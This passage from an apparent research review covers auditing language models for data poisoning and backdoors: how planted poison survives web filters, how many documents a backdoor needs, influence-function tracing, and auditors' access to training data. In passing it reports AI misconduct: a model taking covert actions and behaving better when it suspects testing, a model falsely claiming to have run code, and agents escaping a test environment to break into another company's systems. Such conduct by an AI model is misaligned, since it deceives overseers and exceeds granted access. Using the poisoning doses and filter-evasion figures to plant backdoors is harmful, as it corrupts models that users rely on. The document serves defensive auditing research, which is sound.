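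Nobody knows what a typical real backdoor looks like, so Szablewski et al. and Sheshadri et al. both recommend testing each detection method on models made in many different ways. A method that works on all of them is less likely to depend on traces left by one technique. If a method fails on the easy models, there is little reason to trust it on a real backdoor.

Researchers can also test detection methods on behaviours that nobody planted, as Kane and colleagues did with two. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and training a smaller share of its trainable parameters was enough to make it do so openly than was needed for two comparable models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the full effect for this behaviour, but no effect for two behaviours that an earlier search had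 failed to find in the model. Such tests are better evidence than another planted example, but these covered only two behaviours, both of which researchers had already discovered by other means.

The biggest gap for data poisoning is the stage at which researchers plant the behaviour. AuditBench, the scanner and the two newer methods all used behaviours planted after pretraining. Szablewski and colleagues expect earlier planting to make detection harder, because the behaviour becomes more entangled with everything else the model learns. Auditors could test this directly on models with triggers planted during pretraining, such as Gaperon.

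## What can be learned without retraining the full model?

A full sensitivity test needs a separate training run for every dose and seed, which takes too much compute for the largest models. An auditor can get partial answers with less compute by resuming training from a saved checkpoint, training small models and extrapolating, fine-tuning the finished model, following inserted text through the data filters, or estimating mathematically how much each training example matters. Each method leaves out something that could change the result.

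### Resuming from a checkpoint

To resume a training run faithfully, an auditor needs the training code and optimizer states as well as the saved parameters. The optimizer states are running records of recent gradients that help set the size of each update. Souly and colleagues could resume Pythia's training because its developers had released all three. An auditor who resumes a run repeats only part of the training, so testing poison in the last tenth takes about a tenth of the full run's compute.

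Resumed runs and full runs from scratch both showed that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. But the team tested the switch to German only in resumed runs and the gibberish only in full runs. The agreement is good evidence that resumed runs can identify which factors matter, but not that they give the same threshold as a full run.

The threshold may well differ when poison is inserted after a late checkpoint, because models retain late data better. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added faint noise to some texts throughout pretraining and found the noise easier to detect when it came later. Poison from web pages is spread over the whole run, so a test that inserts all of it late will probably overstate its effect. If the learning rate is already close to zero, the test may understate the effect instead.

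Bordt and Pawelczyk mainly propose running several experiments within one full training run. They put ten into a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the data. One, a poisoning experiment, reproduced two backdoors that Zhang and colleagues had planted in dedicated runs. To check whether the experiments would affect one another, they continued training from existing checkpoints and found negligible interactions. But the ten experiments were dissimilar, and several similar backdoors might still interfere with one another, as Bouger and colleagues' French and German ones did.

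### Extrapolating from small models

Training a 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens takes about 1/470 of the compute needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, so small models are attractive if their results carry over to larger ones.

An auditor could have used small models to predict how many poisoned documents the largest model needed to learn the gibberish backdoor, if the auditor extrapolated the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The smallest and largest models both learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents. An auditor who assumed a constant poison rate would have predicted that the largest model needed about 5,400.

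Whether a backdoor survives later training is harder to predict. An auditor can test extrapolation by setting aside the largest model in a study and predicting its result from the smaller ones. With the ordinary-path trigger, the finished command-line agents typed the harmful command in 0.7% of single attempts at 0.6 billion parameters and 10.9% at 1.7 billion. A straight line through the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts 56% at 4 billion, close to the measured rate of 50.9%. But a power law through the same two points predicts an impossible 104%, and two points give an auditor little basis for choosing between curves whose flaws are less obvious.

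Extrapolating from small models works less well for the planted product preferences in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. At the lowest poison rate, the effect after fine-tuning rose from 1.8 to 3.1 to 4.2 percentage points across the three smallest models. A straight line fitted to those results against the logarithm of model size predicts about 7 points at 1.3 billion parameters, three times the measured 2.3. Some of these differences may be noise, but an auditor relying on the small models would have had the same noise in their data.

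Dose curves for general damage have a similar problem. The curves that Halder and colleagues fitted changed with model size and training time, so a curve from a small model or an early checkpoint does not apply directly to a large, finished one. An auditor could try to extrapolate this change, but that requires several model sizes, repeated runs at each, and one larger model held back to check the prediction.

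### Fine-tuning the finished model

Fine-tuning is the cheapest substitute that still involves training, and outsiders can sometimes do it through a developer's public service. Fine-tuning experiments reproduced the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. However, the number needed in fine-tuning does not apply to pretraining. Qwen3-4B needed about ten times as many poisoned examples as GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the two models learned different behaviours. Changing the learning rate alone changed the number GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more than fourfold.

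A fine-tuning test directly measures the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data, but it is a weak substitute for a test of pretraining data. It leaves out the clean text that the model would train on after the poison in pretraining, and the later change from web documents to conversations.

### Following text through the data filters

The methods above start with poison that is already in the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues developed HalfLife, published in July 2026 with the experiments on product preferences, to estimate how much would get there. For comments on web pages, it multiplies three probabilities:

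P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text captured) × P(passes filters)
= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 Common Crawl pages for signs of a comment system and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced comments in the stored copies with short questions and answers, and ran the program that extracts plain text from web pages for Olmo 3's training data. The program kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.

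The last factor combines three filters. Rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together, the filters passed 5.5% of the pages. They keep or drop whole pages, so whether a comment stays in the data depends largely on the rest of the page.

The team simulated this on crawled pages and posted real comments only on its own test sites, so the 3.4% counts every page with a comment system, whether or not it would publish a stranger's comment. In the team's survey of comment systems, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the final figure to about 0.03%, and moderators would reduce it further. But most of the loss comes from pages with no comments. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching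 the training data is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%.

A filter test can also rule out a poisoning route without any training. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in crawled pages and found no advertisement text, because such crawlers do not run the scripts that load it. They also tested the effect of having a language model rephrase web pages before training, as some developers do. False claims about products survived in 65.3% of documents, but gibberish paired with a trigger survived in only 1.2%. The gibberish backdoor that needs only 250 documents might therefore fail if a developer rephrases web text.

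These figures come from one openly published set of filters, and a commercial developer's filters may behave differently. More importantly, HalfLife measures only exposure. Its result can supply a realistic dose for a training experiment, but that experiment is still needed to measure the effect on a model.

### Estimating the influence of one example

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example were missing. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, give a clear derivation. Let θ be the trained parameters, N the number of training examples, and *g* the gradient of one example's loss. At the minimum of the total loss, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Taking one example away upsets this balance, and the parameters move until it returns:

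θ_without − θ ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹ · *g*.

Here H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the loss curves in every direction. If *f* is the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of a harmful answer, its change is approximately its own gradient times this shift:

*f*(θ_without) − *f*(θ) ≈ (1/N) · ∇*f*ᵀ · H⁻¹ · *g*.

Adding another copy of the example reverses the sign. Both formulas are first-order estimates, which treat the change as linear and so work only for small changes.

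The inverse Hessian converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move. With a single parameter, it is 1 divided by the curvature. If N is 1,000 and *g* is 2, removing the example moves the parameter by 0.0005 where the curvature is 4, but by 0.05 where it is 0.04. Removing one example can therefore move the parameters a long way in a direction where the loss is nearly flat. The full Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is far too large to compute, and practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

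The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and that the trained model sits at an exact minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Language models don't reliably meet any of these conditions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats the scores as a measure of how the trained model responds when an example gets more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what retraining without that example would do.

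### How accurate are the estimates for language models?

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared influence scores with the results of retraining. The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether the highest-scoring training sentences contained that pattern or fact.

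On average, those sentences scored higher than others, but with the best method they made up 86% of the top ten for one grammatical pattern, 30% for another, and at most 35% for facts. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. An auditor tracing a planted claim should expect many unpoisoned documents on the same subject near the top of the list.

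The result also depends on how the auditor defines the behaviour. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B that produced a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a particular context. They ranked the fine-tuning examples and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it placed the poisoned ones first. A random ranking scored 0.105. TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints, scored 0.872 using the model's preference for the wrong answer, 0.481 using the loss on the whole response, and 0.104 using the loss on the explanation alone. Three other gradient methods scored at most 0.23.

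Li and colleagues then removed the examples in the top tenth of TracIn's best ranking and retrained the model. The backdoor's success rate fell from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. So attribution can find the cause of a backdoor, at least in a fine-tuning set where about a tenth of the examples are poisoned. But the team already had prompts that set off the backdoor. Without them, there is no behaviour to trace, so the method cannot reveal an unknown trigger.

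In a test with 5% poisoned data, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) found that the usual gradient methods consistently did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. A method based on the model's internal representations detected nearly all of the poisoned examples.

### Why a coordinated group is harder

The standard estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. This can fail badly when many documents teach the same thing, as a small invented example shows. Suppose one parameter θ controls how strongly a model reacts to a trigger. Each of *m* poisoned documents pulls it towards 1, and everything else in training pulls it towards 0 with a combined strength *c*. Training then ends at

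θ = *m*/(*m* + *c*).

With 250 documents and *c* = 10, θ is 0.96. Removing one document lowers it by only about 0.00015, because the other 249 still train the model to give the same response. Adding up this effect for all 250 documents gives 0.037, but removing them all would lower θ by 0.96, or 26 times as much.

Starting from the clean model produces the opposite error. The first-order estimate for adding one document is a rise of 0.1, so the estimate for all 250 is 25, but the true rise is again 0.96. An auditor could therefore dismiss a dangerous group of documents in a poisoned model, or greatly overestimate the same group's effect before training on it.

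The poisoned model's single effects are so small partly because it already predicts the poison well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. At *p* = 0.99, only a hundredth of the signal remains. TracIn may have done better than the other methods in the backdoor experiment partly because it uses earlier checkpoints, from before the model had fully learned the poison.

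Yu and colleagues also measured how repetition affects attribution. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 50 invented facts and varied the number of differently worded documents per fact. For each fact with *n* documents, they counted how many were among the *n* highest-ranked. As *n* rose from 1 to 50, the share found by a method called TRAK fell from about 90% to under 10%. The share found by EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 70% to 45%.

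Removing the 1 − *p* factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Keyword search also did well throughout, because each invented fact had a distinctive name. Similarly, an auditor who knows a rare trigger string can search the data for it.

These tests assess rankings, but a sensitivity test needs the size of an effect. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that predicted and actual group effects correlated well on several real datasets, even when the predicted sizes were far off. They also showed that this correlation need not hold in general. When Heo and colleagues chose groups of similar examples and retrained small models without them, the correlation ranged from strong to almost zero, depending on the dataset and model.

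Their remedy adds a term for how each pair of examples jointly affects the behaviour, which raised the correlation by up to 0.67. The term corrects for curvature in the behaviour, not for errors in the estimated parameter shift, so it would not fix the trigger example above. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) instead learns interactions from real training runs, by fitting a predictor to the results of training small transformers on many subsets of the data. Where some groups of examples taught the same relation, this predictor was more accurate than a model that added up separate effects. But it requires the repeated training that the auditor hoped to avoid.

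### Exact influence and its cost

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the Hessian approximation by calculating the influence of every example through the entire training run. Its predictions are nearly exact by the standard measure, which compares them with the results of retraining without random subsets of the data. That measure doesn't test coordinated poison well, because removing a random 5% of the data removes only about 5% of the poisoned documents, and the rest keep the backdoor working. The method still adds up first-order effects, so in the trigger example it would also give 0.037 instead of 0.96.

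Each behaviour an auditor studies requires its own pass back through training, which takes an amount of compute comparable to the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to study many behaviours with fewer passes, tested on a language model with 92 million parameters.

Approximate methods need less compute per question, but they first require a gradient for every training example to be searched. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed and stored these gradients for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples of a 70-billion-parameter model, using up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method. Olmo 3's final data mix contained about 830 times as many web documents as that. Computing gradients for a whole pretraining set would take roughly as much compute as the pretraining itself.

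Searching a sample takes less compute than searching the full dataset, but it will probably miss rare poison. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among Olmo 3's 3.15 billion, a random sample of 5 million documents would contain 0.4 of them on average. Auditors can add the poisoned documents to the sample only if they planted them themselves.

The table compares the methods. The costs are rough and exclude repeated runs.

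| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Relative cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | What does poison do if it enters from this point on? | Checkpoint, optimizer state, training code and data | The repeated share of the full run | Poison spread over earlier training |
| Small models | How does the effect change with dose and model size? | Training code and representative data | About 1/470 per run for 600 million parameters instead of 13 billion | Trends that change at larger sizes |
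| Fine-tuning the finished model | Can poisoned fine-tuning data plant this behaviour? | The parameters or a fine-tuning service | Under 1/1,000 of pretraining in the cases above | Whether pretraining poison would have the same effect |
| Filter test | How much inserted text reaches the training data? | Crawled pages and the developer's filters | No model training | Any effect on the model |
| Approximate influence functions | Which examples best explain a known behaviour? | The parameters and training data | One gradient calculation per example searched | Groups that teach the same thing; unknown triggers |
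| Exact influence | How would small changes to the data alter one behaviour? | Everything needed to replay the training run | About one training run per behaviour | Removal of a whole coordinated group |

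## Can an external auditor carry out the test?

An external auditor can run a full poisoning test on a model whose developer has published its training data, and a partial one through a commercial fine-tuning service. To test how bad pretraining data affects a commercial model, the auditor needs the developer to supply data, code and processors. Developers have rarely shared even the data, and a legal duty to undergo audits does not by itself require them to train a model for an auditor.

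### What the test needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability of each token. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and uses the model, which can include training data, source code, documentation, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the results of internal tests.

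A full sensitivity test of pretraining data needs most of these at once.

| What the auditor needs | What it is for | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Building the poisoned and clean training sets | Outside-the-box |
| Filters and training code | Measuring how much poison gets through, and repeating the training | Outside-the-box |
| The recipe, including hyperparameters and the length of each stage | Making the test runs match the real one | Outside-the-box |
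| Checkpoints | Starting from the middle of training | White-box |
| Answers from the trained models | Measuring the behaviour with and without the trigger | Black-box |
| Computing power and engineers' help | Running the training | Technical assistance, a form of outside-the-box access |
| Secure handling | Keeping backdoored models and confidential data from leaking | A condition of access rather than a kind of access |

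An auditor with white-box access to a finished model still needs retraining to carry out the test. With the parameters, the auditor can search for a backdoor, study the model's internal activity or fine-tune the model on poisoned examples, but cannot learn what different pretraining data would have produced.

Anyone can download open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 or Qwen3, and researchers have planted many backdoors in both by training them further. But Meta and Alibaba did not publish the pretraining data, so outsiders can't repeat the original run with a known amount of poisoned data added. Researchers who wanted to poison pretraining from the start had to train their own models.

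An access agreement should list each item the auditor will receive, since the same label can mean different things. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, include training data in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues keep the two separate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. A developer could therefore promise "white-box access" and, under Casper and colleagues' definition, withhold all of its training data.

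### What auditors receive today

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training. They relied partly on their own experience because contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential. Some pilots with METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers, gave more access than usual. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, even these offered only API testing, the model's written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, a few internal documents, one staff interview and the company's assurances on specific points.

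The same team proposes four levels of assurance for future audits. Auditors would receive subsets of the training data at the second level and the training data itself at the third. The team thought the third level possible by early 2027 if companies soon began to invest in it. The methods listed for these levels include repeating the developer's evaluations and monitoring its training runs. At the highest level, which is meant to catch deliberate deception, auditors would check which training runs took place. None of the four levels includes a new training run on altered data.

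Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. At the first level, evaluators learn which topics and sources the developer excluded from the training data, which sensitive topics it kept, and which subjects its fine-tuning covered. At the third, they also receive a detailed breakdown of the data and how the developer selected it. The team found no leading company that had disclosed more about training data than the first level requires.

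There has been little sign of improvement since then. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (June 2026) describes companies as becoming more restrictive about their data as competition grows.

Auditors also have little time. Evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, although an EU code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A small sensitivity test could fit into those four weeks, but a test at the full size of a leading commercial model would not. The twelve-run test of the 4-billion-parameter agent would need about 33 H200s running continuously for the whole four weeks.

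In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI asked developers to expand external evaluators' access to cover a model's raw written reasoning, its internal activity, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. Their main worry is that models recognise tests and behave better in them. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13.2% of the time, and 24.2% after researchers removed the reasoning in which it speculated about being tested. A model that behaves better in tests resembles one with a backdoor triggered by any sign that the situation is real.

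The proposed access would help auditors search for backdoors and test poisoned fine-tuning data, but it does not include training data or new pretraining runs. Under the proposal, external evaluators would also get whatever kinds of access the developer's own evaluators used. This rule would help with a pretraining test only if the developer already runs such tests itself.

### Can more queries or computing replace access?

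If a developer limits access to its model, an auditor might try to compensate with more queries or more compute. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far this works for three audit tasks. They trained probes, small neural networks that carry out an audit using the information available to the auditor, and varied three resources. Access ranged from the model's final answers to its inner layers, data meant the number of queries or recorded answers, and compute meant the number of parameters in the probe. They then looked for combinations that gave equally good audits, to see how much of one resource could replace another.

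The first task was to estimate how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the auditor can already observe the model's outputs, and the estimate is a difference between two averages of those outputs.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The team measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Auditors who saw only the final predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries they made or how large their probe was. On average, seeing the raw score behind each prediction raised AUROC by 0.08, seeing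 the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and seeing the first hidden layer added 0.05.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.90. Access to one hidden layer raised it to 0.98, or to 0.92 with only 100 transcripts. The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and adding training transcripts often lowered the score on these lies.

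The tasks did not include poisoning, so an auditor cannot use these trade-offs to determine how much access a poisoning test needs. But the second and third tasks resemble the search for a planted backdoor. They suggest that examining outputs alone may reveal nothing when they look normal, and that a detector trained on one kind of backdoor may miss others.

A sensitivity test is different because it compares a poisoned model with a clean one. With more queries, an auditor can measure an existing model more precisely but learns nothing about a model that nobody has trained. An auditor who lacks some access can use more computing to train on public data, but the result then applies to a different dataset.

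### Why developers limit access

Training data and the methods for selecting it are among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a full description could help competitors copy them, and that evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of each type of access. For training data, they rated two risks as high: that it could help someone reconstruct the model's capabilities, and that it could leak by accident. These ratings are expert judgement, and the team calls them indicative.

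The secrecy objection is weaker for a poisoning test than for an audit that inspects the dataset, because the auditor doesn't necessarily need to read the data. The auditor can write the poisoned documents and have the developer mix them into the training data. A program can then count how many remain after filtering and report only that number. Brundage and colleagues also point out that privacy law restricts who may see some datasets. This arrangement largely answers that objection, since the auditor would see no personal records.

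Security is a more serious concern. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access, because someone could misuse it to insert a backdoor or remove safeguards. A sensitivity test does not require changes to the production model, since the poison goes into a separate model that can stay on the developer's servers. But they also warn that knowledge of the training process could help someone aim poison at the real model. The test's findings carry the same risk, because they show which documents pass the filters and which doses work. The auditor may have to publish the conclusions without the details.

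Hurel and colleagues recommend safeguards such as systems from which nobody can export files, logs of each session, accounts that expire automatically and contracts that require auditors to destroy data afterwards. Secure enclaves, hardware that keeps each side's information hidden from the other, are a more advanced protection, but an auditor couldn't yet count on them for a confidential pretraining run. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of enclaves by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that has so far covered only small systems that are not in commercial use.

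Audits also take engineers away from other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms and a dedicated contact person, as other industries do. These would shorten the negotiations, but a poisoning test also needs people to run the training. Casper and colleagues note that finding the right settings for fine-tuning alone can take weeks or months, so an auditor who has to rebuild the developer's recipe could spend the whole audit doing so.

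External auditors could afford all but the largest tests. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the most thorough kind costs several million dollars a year. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, the twelve-run test of the 4-billion-parameter agent would cost about $66,000. At the same price and processor speed, a single run of 10^26 operations would cost over $200 million.

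### Arrangements that could work

Five arrangements are possible now or with modest changes. They differ in which data the auditor can test and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can test | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs a test that the auditor designed | Any stage, at the model sizes the developer agrees to train | That the developer followed the design |
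| Auditors work inside the company | Any stage, within the agreed time and questions | That the data and systems they see are the real ones |
| A public institute collaborates with a developer | Whatever the partners choose | That the partners will publish unwelcome results |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Fine-tuning data | That the underlying model and hidden settings stay the same |
| Models with open data | Any stage, within the auditor's budget | That the results carry over to commercial models |

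Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get full access to mock versions of the model and data, develop their tests on these, and then submit the tests for the developer to run on the real ones. For a poisoning test, the auditor could debug the program that inserts the poisoned documents on a mock dataset, set the doses, seeds and test prompts in advance, and give all of this to the developer.

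A developer could leave out the poison and report that the model resisted it, so the auditor should query the trained models directly instead of relying on reported results. It also helps to include a dose so high that the backdoor ought to appear. If it doesn't, the auditor has reason to ask what went wrong. A developer could still omit the poison only at the lower doses. To make that harder to hide, the auditor can put random strings, called canaries, in the same documents and check whether the model assigns them higher probability than similar strings that were left out. Brundage and colleagues envisage cryptographic records that prove how a training run took place, but only at their third assurance level.

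**Auditors work inside the company.** They can see the data pipeline directly, and the data stays on site. Other fields also use on-site inspection. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

Such access can be narrow, as it was after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. In six days, the 16 processors from the agent study could pretrain one 4-billion-parameter model, with no time left for a control. A useful on-site test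 would need a longer stay and a reserved share of the company's processors.

Anthropic's 72-model experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute shows that a developer and a public body can run a large poisoning test together. But the partners studied models they had trained for the experiment, so it was not an audit of a Claude model that people use. Anthropic was also a partner in the research rather than its subject.

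After METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Casper and colleagues quote this as evidence that auditors need technical help, but warn that a developer with too much influence undermines an audit's independence. In a poisoning test, the developer's engineers can help with the training code without knowing which prompts the auditor will use to measure the result.

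Fine-tuning through an API needs the least cooperation. Souly and colleagues used it to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. An auditor can create a matched clean model by fine-tuning on the same data without the poison.

However, the auditor doesn't control the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version when demand is high, without telling anyone. If this happened between the poisoned runs and the clean ones, the auditor could mistake the change for an effect of the poison. Alternating the two kinds of run reduces this risk. If the service screens customers' uploads, a backdoor may also fail because the screening removed the poisoned examples, rather than because the model is resistant to them.

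**Models with open data.** An auditor can obtain the data and code for every stage of Olmo 3 without asking permission, and other teams can repeat the work. This is currently the best option for an outsider who wants to study pretraining, although a commercial developer's data and filters may lead to different results.

An auditor could measure a full dose curve on an open model, then ask a developer to train six models of the same size on its own data, using three seeds at one dose and three for a clean control. These runs would show whether the open model's result at that dose holds for the developer's data, but not whether it holds at the developer's full scale.

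### What current rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to giving auditors the data they need. Developers that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (quoted in Hurel et al.). Charnock and colleagues read Appendix 3.4 as requiring signatories to give evaluation teams training data, test sets and past results where appropriate to the risk and the method.

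The implications for external auditors are less clear. Apollo Research describes the access in Appendix 3.4 as a standard for in-house evaluators and suggests that new guidelines on Appendix 3.5 could clarify what counts as state-of-the-art access. Even on the broader reading, a developer and an auditor could disagree about whether a poisoning test is appropriate to a given risk. An evaluator who receives the data would still need the training code and processors to run it on.

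New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer can do both without giving an auditor any training data.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could let outsiders ask about data poisoning every year. But an auditor can check many of a developer's safety practices by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing existing models, so an annual audit does not necessarily require a new training run.

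Three major federal AI proposals were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could make on-site tests easier to arrange. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

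A regulator with the power to block a model might ask for a poisoning test as a condition of approval. That would still differ from a general right to have a model retrained, which would oblige a developer to use computing power and staff time on a model it can never sell, and to store that model safely afterwards. A duty to be audited only obliges the developer to let someone examine what it already has. A law creating a right to retraining would have to specify the training stage, the model's size, who pays, and who keeps the poisoned model. It could limit the burden by requiring only small models, trained on the developer's own data after that data has passed through the developer's own filters.
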